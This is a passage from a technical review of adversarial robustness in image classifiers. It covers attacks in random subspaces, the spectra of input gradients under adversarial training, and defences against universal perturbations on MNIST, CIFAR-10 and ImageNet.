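| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

With 1% of the dimensions, the law is still accurate on average to within 10%. The spread is larger on MNIST mostly because of chance, since 1% of the dimensions is about 8 directions there and about 1,500 on ImageNet. The close fit suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat at this scale. They also looked flat in two-dimensional slices, except where the regions of several classes met.

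Fawzi and colleagues also tried a subspace that was not strictly random, built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had one dimension for every 228 in the full image space, so the law predicts a perturbation about 15 times as long as the shortest one in the full space. They found a combination of the words that was too faint to see but made the network classify the image as a pineapple.

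Godfrey and colleagues measured attack success rates instead of distances, and they varied the norm. Their networks, all with standard training, were a small convolutional network for MNIST (98.95% accuracy), a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 (91.72%) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (72.84%). In most experiments, the subspace was a random set of pixel values, redrawn for each image. They tried 32 perturbation budgets and 32 subspace dimensions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each on 10,000 ImageNet images.

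Each attack ran for 16 steps of PGD. The researchers chose the step size carefully, because an attack with too short a step never reaches the edge of its budget, and its low success could then look like an effect of dimension. For ℓ2 attacks, they set each step to half the budget. They counted every wrong answer as a success, including answers that were wrong before the attack. Their success rate on ImageNet therefore starts at about 27% with no perturbation, so it is not a fooling rate in the sense used here.

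At a fixed budget, success fell substantially only once the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions. The results fit the law that success depends only on ε(k/d)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula comes from a linear classifier f(x) = wᵀx + b whose attacker can change k random pixel values, with a perturbation of ℓp size at most ε:

1. The attacker can change the score by at most ε times the ℓq norm of the k weights within reach, which is (Σ|wᵢ|^q)^(1/q). For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, and each pixel value moves by ε and contributes ε|wᵢ|.
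2. The attack succeeds if this change is at least as large as |f(x)|.
3. For a random choice of k values, the sum of |wᵢ|^q is on average k/d times the sum over all d values.
4. Taking the q-th root, the norm within reach is about (k/d)^(1/q) times the norm of all the weights. The budget and the dimension therefore affect success only through ε(k/d)^(1/q).

The last step is exact for ℓ∞ budgets but approximate for ℓ2 budgets, because the average of a square root is not the square root of the average. The ℓ2 error is small when k is large.

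The derivation also assumes that a perturbation has the same size when expressed in the subspace's own coordinates. This is true in any norm when the subspace is a set of pixels, but for a randomly rotated subspace it generally holds only in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ result from Godfrey and colleagues therefore applies to random sets of pixels and may not carry over to random directions. They also tested rotated subspaces on MNIST with ℓ2 budgets and got similar results.

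To convert a budget from k dimensions to k′ dimensions, multiply it by (k/k′)^(1/q). Starting from the usual CIFAR-10 budgets for full-dimensional attacks, the law predicts the same success rate along each column below:

| Pixel values available | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (all) | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| 768 | 1 | 32/255 |
| 192 | 2 | 128/255 |
| 48 | 4 | 512/255 |

The last ℓ∞ budget is impossible because pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so an attacker limited to 48 random pixel values cannot make up for the lost dimensions with a larger ℓ∞ budget. According to the law, a larger ℓ2 budget can still make up for them, but the perturbation must be eight times as long.

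The formula does not hold for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. In a linear classifier, the best ℓ1 attack puts the whole budget on the pixel value with the largest weight among those it can change. The exponent 1/q is then zero, so the formula implies that dimension has no effect, but in the experiments it had one when k was small. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate of ℓ1 attacks fell at the largest budgets. A true fooling rate cannot fall as the budget grows, and Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their PGD attack was failing.

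### Why random subspaces miss particular directions

Under the law, if adversarial training only shrinks the vulnerability directions, the curves for different dimensions would still coincide after rescaling, and the common curve would move to larger budgets by the factor c by which the margins grew. If c is 3, an ℓ2 attack that needed a budget of 0.5 in the full space would need 1.5, and one that needed 2 in a sixteenth of the dimensions would need 6.

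Removal and replacement give the same prediction. A random k-dimensional subspace captures, on average, k/d of the squared length of any unit vector, whichever way the vector points. In terms of the matrix Σ (the average of ηηᵀ), the average squared alignment is

E[tr(Π_V Σ)] = (k/d) · tr(Σ) = k/d,

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues, which for Σ is always 1. It makes no difference whether one eigenvalue is 0.9 or all 784 are equal. Adversarial training could remove every dominant direction, and the average alignment with random subspaces would stay the same.

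The adversarially trained LeNet's lower fooling rate therefore most likely reflects larger margins, perhaps along with a change in curvature. It provides no evidence about whether the dominant gradient directions survived.

The variation between random subspaces is more informative than the average across them. In a linear classifier, all the gradients are identical, so a subspace that aligns well with one aligns well with all. With k = 8, the alignment typically varies between subspaces by about a quarter of its average. If the gradients point evenly in all directions, every subspace has the same average squared alignment with them. Testing many small subspaces, each on the same large set of images, could reveal this difference. Godfrey and colleagues drew a new subspace for each image, which averages out the difference.

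Random subspaces are still useful for measuring the growth in margins. Suppose attacks in random subspaces need twice the perturbation budget to reach the same fooling rate after adversarial training. If training only shrinks the vulnerability directions, attacks along the standard network's top eigenvector should also need twice the budget. If they need five times the budget, the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from lower alignment or a change in curvature.

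Even if adversarial training removes the old vulnerability directions, so that they work no better than random ones, the network is not necessarily safe. The 2022 version of Dohmatob and colleagues' paper includes an example in which every direction is equally dangerous. The positive region is a ball of radius 1, with inputs spread uniformly inside it. The gradients point evenly in all directions, so there is no dominant subspace to remove. In 784 dimensions, shifting every input by 0.2 along any single fixed direction pushes at least 98% of them out of the ball. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so an attacker who can choose any direction for each input would need a perturbation of only about 0.001 on average.

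### Tests since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the LeNet comparison on a larger adversarially trained network. The closest later work either examines where perturbations lie or attacks undefended networks.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, show that a random subspace can miss directions that an attack depends on. For each MNIST image, they used the network's weights and the pattern of active units to compute a small subspace in which the network should be especially sensitive. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay in this subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. Because the sensitive subspace changes from image to image, the result does not identify a fixed set of directions that work across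 images.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers. The attacks used only directions in which the data vary little. PGD in that subspace was much more successful than random noise of the same size. But PGD in a random subspace would also be more successful than random noise, because PGD optimizes the perturbation. Showing that the low-variance directions are especially vulnerable would require comparing these results with PGD in random subspaces of the same dimension.

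Only *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* compares standard and adversarially trained networks, but it measures how an attack changes an image's singular values rather than fooling rates in a subspace. It treats each colour channel as a matrix, whose singular values measure the strength of its component patterns. On ImageNet, the changes were more tightly clustered around zero for an adversarially trained WideResNet-50 than for standard networks of other designs. Perturbations can alter only a few singular values of each image and still point in a different direction for each one, so this result does not show whether adversarial training made a fixed subspace more or less effective for attacks.

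## How adversarial training changes the spectrum of input gradients

A random subspace has the same average alignment with a network's gradients whichever way they point, so researchers have to examine the gradients themselves to find out whether adversarial training breaks up the dominant gradient directions. They do this with two different matrices, and "spectrum" can refer to the spectrum of either one.

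### Two spectra

The first matrix, the Jacobian J(x), describes a single input. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it is a 10 × 3,072 matrix whose rows are the gradients of the ten class scores. A small perturbation v changes the scores by J(x)v. The singular values of J(x) measure how strongly the network amplifies perturbations along perpendicular directions called singular vectors. The largest singular value is the most that any perturbation of length 1 can change the scores. With only one score, the Jacobian is a single gradient, and its only singular value is the length of that gradient.

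The second matrix, Σ, is the average of ηηᵀ over many inputs. Its eigenvalues measure how much different inputs share gradient directions, and the spectral share s_k is the sum of the k largest. Because η has length 1 at every input, Σ does not depend on the gradients' lengths.

Neither spectrum determines the other. Suppose a one-score classifier has a gradient of length 10 at each of 1,000 inputs, so the singular value at each input is 10. If all the gradients point the same way, s₁ is 1, and if they are mutually perpendicular, s₁ is 0.001. If training shortened every gradient to length 1 without changing its direction, the singular values would fall tenfold and s₁ would stay the same.

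The Jacobian of a CIFAR-10 network's ten class scores at a single image has at most ten nonzero singular values, however the network was trained. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the ten scores sum to zero, so the loss gradient at that image lies in a space of at most nine dimensions. Finding that attacks on one image follow a few directions is therefore expected, and it isn't evidence that other images share those directions.

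Several other matrices are easy to confuse with these two. Dohmatob and colleagues also write J, but for a matrix whose rows are unit gradients at different inputs, so their JᵀJ/n estimates Σ. The Fisher information matrix that Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) used in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* is also an average of gradient outer products, but over the possible labels of one input. It therefore belongs with the Jacobian, as do the sensitive directions that Johnson and Rim compute.

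*Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (2019) and *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) average over inputs but keep the gradients at full length. If 1% of inputs have gradients 100 times as long as the rest, those inputs contribute 99% of the total in their matrices but only 1% in Σ. Adversarial training changes gradient lengths a great deal, so it could change the unnormalised spectrum without changing the direction of any gradient.

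### Projected gradient descent as a power method

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that under certain conditions adversarial training amounts to a penalty on the first spectrum. Their proof compares PGD with the power method, a standard procedure for finding a matrix's largest singular value:

1. Start with a random direction v.
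2. Compute Jv, the change in the scores, and rescale it to length 1. Call the result u.
3. Compute Jᵀu, which carries that change back to the input, and rescale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Go back to step 2.

Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value, then rescales v. If the largest singular value is 2 and the next is 1, the ratio of the first component to the second grows by a factor of four per round, or about a thousand over five rounds. So v quickly converges to the direction that the network amplifies most.

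PGD does nearly the same thing if the attacker tries to move the scores as far as possible from their original values. Running the network on the perturbed image gives the change in the scores, and differentiating the loss multiplies that change by Jᵀ. But PGD adds the new direction to the current perturbation instead of replacing it, and the Jacobian may change as the image moves.

Theorem 1 assumes both differences away. It takes the limit of an infinitely large step, so that after projection only the newest direction counts. It also requires a budget small enough for every allowed perturbation to stay within one linear piece of a ReLU network, where the Jacobian is constant. For an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation then changes the scores by exactly εσ₁, where σ₁ is the largest singular value, and adversarial training minimises

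average of [ L(f(x), y) + λ ε σ₁(J(x)) ]

where L is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image and λ is the weight on the adversarial term. For other norms, an operator norm takes the place of σ₁. It is the largest change in the scores, measured in one norm, that a perturbation of size 1 in another norm can cause. The penalty is "data-dependent" because it applies to the Jacobian at the training images. A penalty on the weight matrices would instead limit amplification everywhere, including in regions with no images.

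The theorem's conditions don't cover most adversarial training, which uses cross-entropy. With that loss, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label fixes the direction u, so PGD won't necessarily converge to the top singular vector. For an ℓ∞ budget with score changes measured in ℓ2, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard. In that case, the theorem shows that two approximate procedures match, but neither is guaranteed to find the true maximum.

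The penalty is also a separate term for each image. It reduces the largest amplification at that image, and its value would be the same whether all images shared their worst direction or each had its own. The theorem therefore predicts a smaller first spectrum but nothing about s_k.

### Singular values and alignment after training

To test the theory, Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in four ways. They used standard training, adversarial training, a direct penalty on the largest singular value at each training image, and a "global" penalty on the weight matrices. They set the ℓ2 budget to 1.75, the smallest value at which PGD fooled the standard network on almost every image. Accuracy on unmodified images was 93.5% for the standard network and between 81.5% and 84.6% for the other three.

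They then estimated the Jacobian at 200 test images and their perturbed versions. For each, they froze the pattern of active units, ran randomly perturbed copies through the network and fitted a linear regression to the outputs. Adversarial training and the direct penalty lowered the singular values substantially, while the global penalty had almost no effect. The researchers plotted the spectra without stating values, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

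These were the singular values of the last hidden layer, whose scale is arbitrary, like the length of a gradient, so the spectra alone cannot show that the decision boundary moved away. The accuracy curves are better evidence. The adversarially trained network and the one with the direct penalty were about equally robust, and both were far more robust than the standard network, while the global penalty barely helped. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) also warns that some earlier reasoning about why Jacobian penalties protect networks can be misleading.

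*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reported that adversarial training lowered the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, on perturbed inputs. Penalizing the Jacobian directly lowered it much further.

Roth and colleagues also found that, in every trained network they tested, adversarial perturbations aligned most closely with the singular vectors that had the largest singular values. The cosine similarity fell steadily as the singular values decreased. An untrained random network showed no such pattern. Alignment with the top singular vector weakened as the perturbation budget grew, but it was stronger in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one.

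They also found that the adversarially trained network stayed close to linear around test images, for perturbations up to about the training budget. This fits the stronger alignment, because the direction that looked worst at the image remained effective for the attack. The standard network curved more, and its largest singular value rose quickly with distance from the image.

After adversarial training, each image still had a worst direction, though the network amplified it less and attacks followed it more closely. This looks like shrinking, but Roth and colleagues compared each network's perturbations only with that network's own singular vectors. They did not check whether an image's worst direction was the same before and after training.

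### Shorter and sparser gradients

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) quantified the change in gradient length by comparing public ImageNet networks on 10,000 validation images. They measured the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Multiplying this norm by an ℓ∞ perturbation budget gives the largest increase in the loss that a linear approximation predicts.

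| Network | Average ℓ1 norm, standard | Average ℓ1 norm, adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 | 53 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 | 104 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 | 71 |

The loss gradient also shrinks when a network becomes very confident, because the loss is then nearly flat, so these ratios do not mean that the boundary moved 50 or 100 times further away. For example, ten-step PGD failed against the standard ResNet-50 on 0.25% of the images, about 25 of them, and their average gradient norm was only 0.03. On the images where PGD failed against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average was 11.78. A stronger set of attacks fooled the standard network on every image, so PGD had probably failed because the gradients were too small to give it a useful direction.

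An experiment that directly penalized gradient length gives firmer evidence that it matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B network only on unmodified images, with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Under attack at the usual budget of 4/255, it classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network and 0% for a standard one.

Roth and colleagues argued that gradient penalties could not give enough protection, because a single gradient corresponds to only one iteration of the power method. The newer experiments suggest that the activation function matters more. The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, whose gradient jumps between linear pieces, but worked well when smooth units replaced them.

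Shorter gradients can therefore provide most of the robustness of adversarial training. Among these results, this is the best evidence that adversarial training shrinks vulnerability directions rather than removing them. However, the penalty may also have changed the gradients' direction. The same researchers made networks considerably more robust by forcing the gradients to concentrate on the edges of objects, without explicitly penalizing their length.

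There is direct evidence that ℓ∞ adversarial training turns gradients. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, measured how sparse the gradients are, that is, how far a few pixel values dominate them. One of their measures is the share of entries below a fixed threshold, which rises automatically when gradients get shorter. Another, Hoyer sparsity, avoids this problem. For a gradient g with d entries it is

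(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1),

which is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. Multiplying g by a constant does not change it.

The Hoyer sparsity of input gradients rose with the training budget for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet when the budget was ℓ∞, but not when it was ℓ2. Lunk and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient norm that each kind of training penalises. An ℓ∞ attack can raise the loss more when the gradient's ℓ1 norm is larger, so ℓ∞ training penalises that norm, and ℓ1 penalties are well known to favour sparse solutions. They prove a version of this for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, using a close variant of adversarial training and a budget that goes to zero.

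Hoyer sparsity depends only on a gradient's direction, so its change under ℓ∞ training shows that the training changes the direction of at least some gradients as well as shrinking them. But the sparsity of each gradient does not determine how much the gradients of different images overlap. For example, if every gradient has only 100 nonzero entries, s₁₀₀ is 1 when they are the same 100 pixel values in every image, but could be close to zero when they follow an object that appears in a different place each time.

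### What κ counts

*The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied how to choose a small set of training images that still yields a robust network. It also compared two ResNet-18 networks, one given standard training and the other trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the predictions on an image and on its perturbed version. A number κ was 12 after standard training and 143 after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This increase seems at first to show that the directions are much more spread out after adversarial training.

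κ counts directions of variation in a network's features, not gradient directions. The features are the 512 numbers that the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 produces for each image. Ramesh and colleagues collected them over many images and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most. κ is the smallest number of these directions needed to account for 95% of the variance.

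A value of 12 is about as expected for a standard network with ten classes. If the features of each class formed a tight cluster, nearly all the variance would lie between the ten cluster centres, which span at most nine dimensions. A value of 143 means that the adversarially trained network's features vary along many more dimensions, and plots of them also show less distinct clusters. The researchers conclude that robust networks use more of their capacity. This is plausible, but they report κ for only one network of each kind and only at the 95% cut-off.

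None of this determines s_k. For example, suppose a linear network has features Ax, for some matrix A, and score wᵀAx. Depending on A and the images, κ can be anything from 1 to 512, but the gradient is Aᵀw at every image, so s₁ is always 1. Features can therefore spread over more dimensions while the gradients stay on a single line. The change from 12 to 143 is evidence that the features spread out more inside the network, but it doesn't show whether the vulnerable input directions did too.

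The rank of the weight matrices is also only indirect evidence, and it suggests the opposite. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites a finding by Langenberg and colleagues that adversarial training tends to make weight matrices sparser and lower in effective rank, a measure of how many singular directions are significant.

Only the first layer's rank directly limits how many dimensions the input gradients span across all images. Every input gradient is a linear combination of the rows of the first weight matrix, so if that matrix has rank r, the gradients lie in a space of at most r dimensions and s_r = 1. A low-rank matrix in a later layer limits the gradient at each image to a few dimensions, but those dimensions can differ between images because different units are active.

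*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares the directions of weights rather than their rank. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the effective weights of PGD-trained networks aligned less with the data's main directions of variation than those of standard networks did. This suggests that adversarial training changes the directions that hidden units respond to, but it does not show how much the resulting gradients overlap.

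### Concentration across inputs

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) provides a baseline for standard networks that is close to the second spectrum. It reports the singular values of a matrix of unit vectors perpendicular to the decision boundary near many images, for an ImageNet network called CaffeNet. These singular values fell off quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. The perpendicular directions near different images therefore overlap more than random directions would. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained network.

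The closest comparison before and after adversarial training comes from Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*. They compared a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with one trained using TRADES on an ℓ∞ budget. For each network, they computed an ℓ2 perturbation for every image, stacked the perturbations into a matrix and found its singular vectors. They then measured how strongly ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations pointed along each singular vector.

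In the standard network, the mean squared projection of the perturbations fell off gradually, and the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. After TRADES training, all three kinds of perturbation lay mostly within the first 250 directions, beyond which the mean squared projection was less than 10% of its maximum. Adversarial training had concentrated the perturbations in fewer directions, whereas removing the vulnerable directions would have spread them out.

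If every ℓ2 perturbation δ had length ε and pointed exactly along the gradient, the average of δδᵀ would be ε²Σ, and we could compute s_k directly from it. But PGD perturbations bend away from the initial gradient when the network is curved, so some of the spread in the standard network may come from curvature. Patil and colleagues consider curvature the main difference between the networks.

The 10% threshold also does not show that the first 250 directions hold most of the total. More than 2,800 directions lie beyond them, and if each were just under the threshold, together they could far outweigh the first 250. In the worst case, the first 250 would hold only about 8% of the total, the same as 250 random directions. Their true share is probably far higher. The researchers also did not test whether the 250 directions were already important in the standard network, so the concentration could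 reflect either shrinking or replacement.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) provides evidence that input gradients have less in common across images after adversarial training. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half, chosen at random to be the top or bottom, and an uninformative pattern in the other. The digit determined the image's class. Standard networks had large gradients in both halves. Shah and colleagues attribute the large gradients in the half without the digit to other images in the dataset that had their digit there. ℓ2 adversarially trained networks had large gradients only in the half with the digit.

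To see how this would affect Σ, consider an idealised case in which every digit produces the same gradient pattern in its block. If each image's gradient contains the pattern in both halves, all the unit gradients are identical and s₁ is 1. If it contains the pattern only where the digit is, half of the gradients lie in the top block and half in the bottom, so s₁ falls to 0.5. The gradients are now more specific to each image, but two directions still capture them all, so s₂ is still 1.

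So both experiments could be right, because adversarial training could lower s_k for small k and raise it for larger k. As an invented example, suppose one direction holds 20% of a standard network's Σ and the rest is spread evenly over the other 3,071 directions, while adversarial training spreads all of Σ evenly over 250 directions. Then s₁ falls from 0.2 to 0.004, but s₂₅₀ rises from about 0.26 to 1. An attacker limited to the single best direction would lose most of the alignment, while one with 250 directions would gain alignment.

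There appears to be no published measurement of s_k before and after adversarial training, for any k. Existing results support shrinking in that gradients become much shorter and each image keeps a worst direction, which the network amplifies less. They also show that ℓ∞ training changes the gradients' direction. It is still uncertain whether the gradients of different images become more or less alike, and the answer may depend on how many directions the attacker can use.

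## Universal perturbations, one direction shared by many inputs

Adversarial training may affect a single direction differently from a set of 250, so one-dimensional attacks need separate treatment. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and can then add to any new image. Most universal attacks also fix the pattern's strength and sign, but the fooling rate of the line through the pattern is defined by letting the attacker choose both for each image. The success rate of a universal attack is therefore a lower bound on that fooling rate.

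### Building the pattern image by image

*Universal adversarial perturbations* builds a pattern v from a set of training images as follows:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding v already changes its label, leave v alone.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra step that carries x + v across the decision boundary, and add that step to v.
4. If v is now larger than the budget, project it back.
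5. Go through the images again until v fools the desired share of them.

Step 3 uses one image at a time, so the procedure doesn't guarantee a pattern that works across images, but it produced one for all six ImageNet networks in the paper. Patterns computed from 10,000 training images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, changed the prediction on 77.8% (VGG-19) to 93.7% (VGG-F) of 50,000 new images. The pattern for VGG-19 also changed each of the other five networks' predictions on at least 53% of images.

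The paper attributes this success to the boundary's perpendicular directions, whose singular values fall off quickly, and tests the explanation on CaffeNet. It draws a random vector of ℓ2 length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. An average image has a length of about 50,000. The random vector fooled nearly 38% of images not used to compute the subspace. A random vector of the same length from the full space fooled 10%, and the optimised universal perturbation fooled 85%. The fooling rate of the 100-dimensional subspace must be at least about 38% at this budget, because an attacker who chose the best vector in it for each image would fool at least as many images as the random vector did.

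A universal perturbation of length 2,000 needs little alignment with the gradients. The paper estimates that a random perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. By the square-root law, that image is then about 20,000/√150,528 ≈ 52 from the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, the universal perturbation crosses it with an alignment of only 52/2,000, or 0.026. This is ten times the typical alignment of a random direction, but it corresponds to an eigenvalue of Σ of only 0.0007. A network can therefore have a universal perturbation even if no small set of directions accounts for much of its gradients.

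The pattern is not unique. Running the algorithm on the same images in five different orders gave five patterns for GoogLeNet, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between any two. A defence that blocks one of these patterns may leave the others nearly intact.

### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, find a pattern for a whole batch of images at once. They look for the perturbation that most changes the output of a chosen hidden layer. A small perturbation v changes that output by about J(x)v, where J(x) is now the Jacobian of the hidden layer instead of the class scores. They maximise

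the sum over the images x of ‖J(x)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖_p = ε,

with p = ∞ and q = 10. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking the Jacobians of all the images. For an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, that matrix would occupy about 30 terabytes. A version of the power method avoids storing it, because it needs only the products of the matrix and its transpose with a vector.

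With p = q = 2, this would be the ordinary power method. If the layer also output a single score with gradients of length 1, the result would be the top eigenvector of Σ. The eigenvector theorem applies to this direction, and Dohmatob and colleagues used the same direction, apart from centring, to attack MNIST networks.

With 64 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the best layer of each network gave fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that the image-by-image method needed roughly 3,000 images to reach similar rates. Layers close to the input tended to work best, and the patterns they produced looked like densely packed edges.

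A layer's singular value did not reliably predict the fooling rate. One VGG-19 layer with a singular value of 785 produced the pattern with the 60% fooling rate, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 produced one with a rate of only 52%. A perturbation can greatly change a hidden layer without changing the predicted class. The smaller singular values that Roth and colleagues measured after adversarial training are therefore only a rough guide to how much harder universal attacks became.

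### Training on a fixed pool

The simplest defence is to train the network on universal perturbations. *Universal adversarial perturbations* tried this on VGG-F by computing a pool of ten patterns and adding one of them to each training image with probability one half. After five more epochs (passes through the training data), a newly computed pattern fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. A second round with a new pool raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds did not lower it below 76.2%.

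The network therefore remained vulnerable to some universal pattern after every round. The patterns in the pool may have stopped working and new ones taken their place, or the old patterns may have stayed effective. The paper does not report the old pool's fooling rate on the retrained network, which would distinguish the two.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that defences that train on a fixed pool of perturbations overfit to that pool, which stays the same while the network changes. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this problem by computing new perturbations at every step, but for individual images rather than for many at once.

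### How far adversarial training raises the budget

For each network, Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which a single universal perturbation caused errors on 75% of images. They computed new perturbations for every network, using a version of PGD that raises the average loss over many images. A better attack might succeed with a smaller budget, so their figures are upper bounds.

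For CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-20 was trained further on a mixture of unmodified and perturbed images. The table shows the results of ordinary adversarial training with both kinds of image weighted equally. Perturbation budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Training budget | Accuracy on unmodified images | Universal budget for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| 2 | 91.8% | 30.6 |
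| 4 | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| 8 | 85.4% | 42.3 |
| 14 | 71.8% | 61.3 |
| 22 | 64.5% | 93.3 |
| 26 | 62.2% | 63.8 |

The jump to 93.3 and back shows that individual figures are noisy, but the overall increase is clear. It may be an underestimate, because the 75% includes errors on unmodified images, which leaves fewer errors for the attacker to cause in the less accurate networks.

Adversarial training protects against universal perturbations much larger than the perturbations used in training. Training against perturbations of size 2 gives no guarantee about perturbations of size 15, yet it doubled the size that a universal perturbation needed. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a universal perturbation needed a size of 8.4 against the standard network. Training only on perturbed images raised the needed size to 20.2 with a training budget of 2 and to 28.9 with a training budget of 8. Mixing in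 unmodified images gave less consistent results on this subset. The needed size was 17.9 with a training budget of 2 but only 13.9 with a training budget of 10.

### Training against patterns that keep changing

Two methods compute shared perturbations during training. The first, shared adversarial training, proposed by Mummadi and colleagues, splits each batch into groups of s images and uses PGD to find one perturbation for each group. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. As s grows, the perturbations depend less on individual images and become more like universal ones. The method also caps the loss on each image, because otherwise PGD could maximise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong about only a few images.

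On CIFAR-10, one network trained with groups of 64 reached a universal budget of 44.1 at 89.9% accuracy, compared with 38.1 for ordinary adversarial training at nearly the same accuracy.

*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) keeps a single perturbation throughout training. For each batch, it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, then takes one gradient-sign step to make the perturbation more harmful. This takes about twice as long as standard training and roughly a quarter as long as adversarial training with seven-step PGD. Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether a perturbation that changes so gradually could adapt quickly enough as the network's weights change.

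The results suggest it can. Shafahi and colleagues attacked each trained CIFAR-10 network with a new universal perturbation and with image-specific 20-step PGD, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

| Training | Unmodified images | Universal attack | Image-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, single-step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
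| Adversarial, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

On ImageNet, a universal attack with a budget of 10 reduced a standard AlexNet's accuracy from 56.4% to 3.9%. An AlexNet trained with universal adversarial training had a lower accuracy of 49.5% on unmodified images, but its accuracy under attack was 42.0%.

Defending against universal perturbations therefore reduces accuracy less than defending against image-specific ones. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, report a similar advantage for certified training, which aims to make models provably robust. Their method for universal perturbations gave up to 10.3% better accuracy on unmodified images than certified training against image-specific attacks.

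More recently, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) observed in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that a universal perturbation concentrates the activity of deep layers in a few units. They fine-tuned networks on images perturbed to produce this concentration, without computing any universal perturbations for training. The share of images pushed into the attacker's chosen class fell from 71.4% to 0.2% on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and from 93.3% to 3.1% on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet. In the VGG-F experiment, newly computed perturbations still fooled the retrained network on most images, so figures like these demonstrate removal only if the attacker recomputes the perturbation for the retrained network.

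### Whether shared directions lose more than others

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is more effective against universal perturbations than against image-specific ones. Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results seem to confirm this. At a budget of 8, a universal attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by about 1 point, while an image-specific attack lowers it by more than 41 points.

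However, shrinking alone could produce the same result, because a universal perturbation has to be larger than an image-specific one even in a standard network. Suppose adversarial training triples every distance to the decision boundary. With a budget of 8, a universal perturbation that once needed 5 now fails because it needs 15, while an image-specific perturbation that once needed 1 still succeeds because it needs only 3.

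Comparing how much each budget grew is more informative. Shrinking the directions multiplies both budgets by the same factor, whereas removing the shared directions would raise the universal budget by more. Mummadi and colleagues measured both budgets on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The attacker had to make the network output the labels of one particular street scene, whatever the photograph showed, with at least 95% of pixels matching. They report that ordinary adversarial training increased the image-specific budget by a factor of 4, and the standard network's figure below is calculated from that factor.

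| Training | Image-specific budget | Universal budget | Universal ÷ image-specific |
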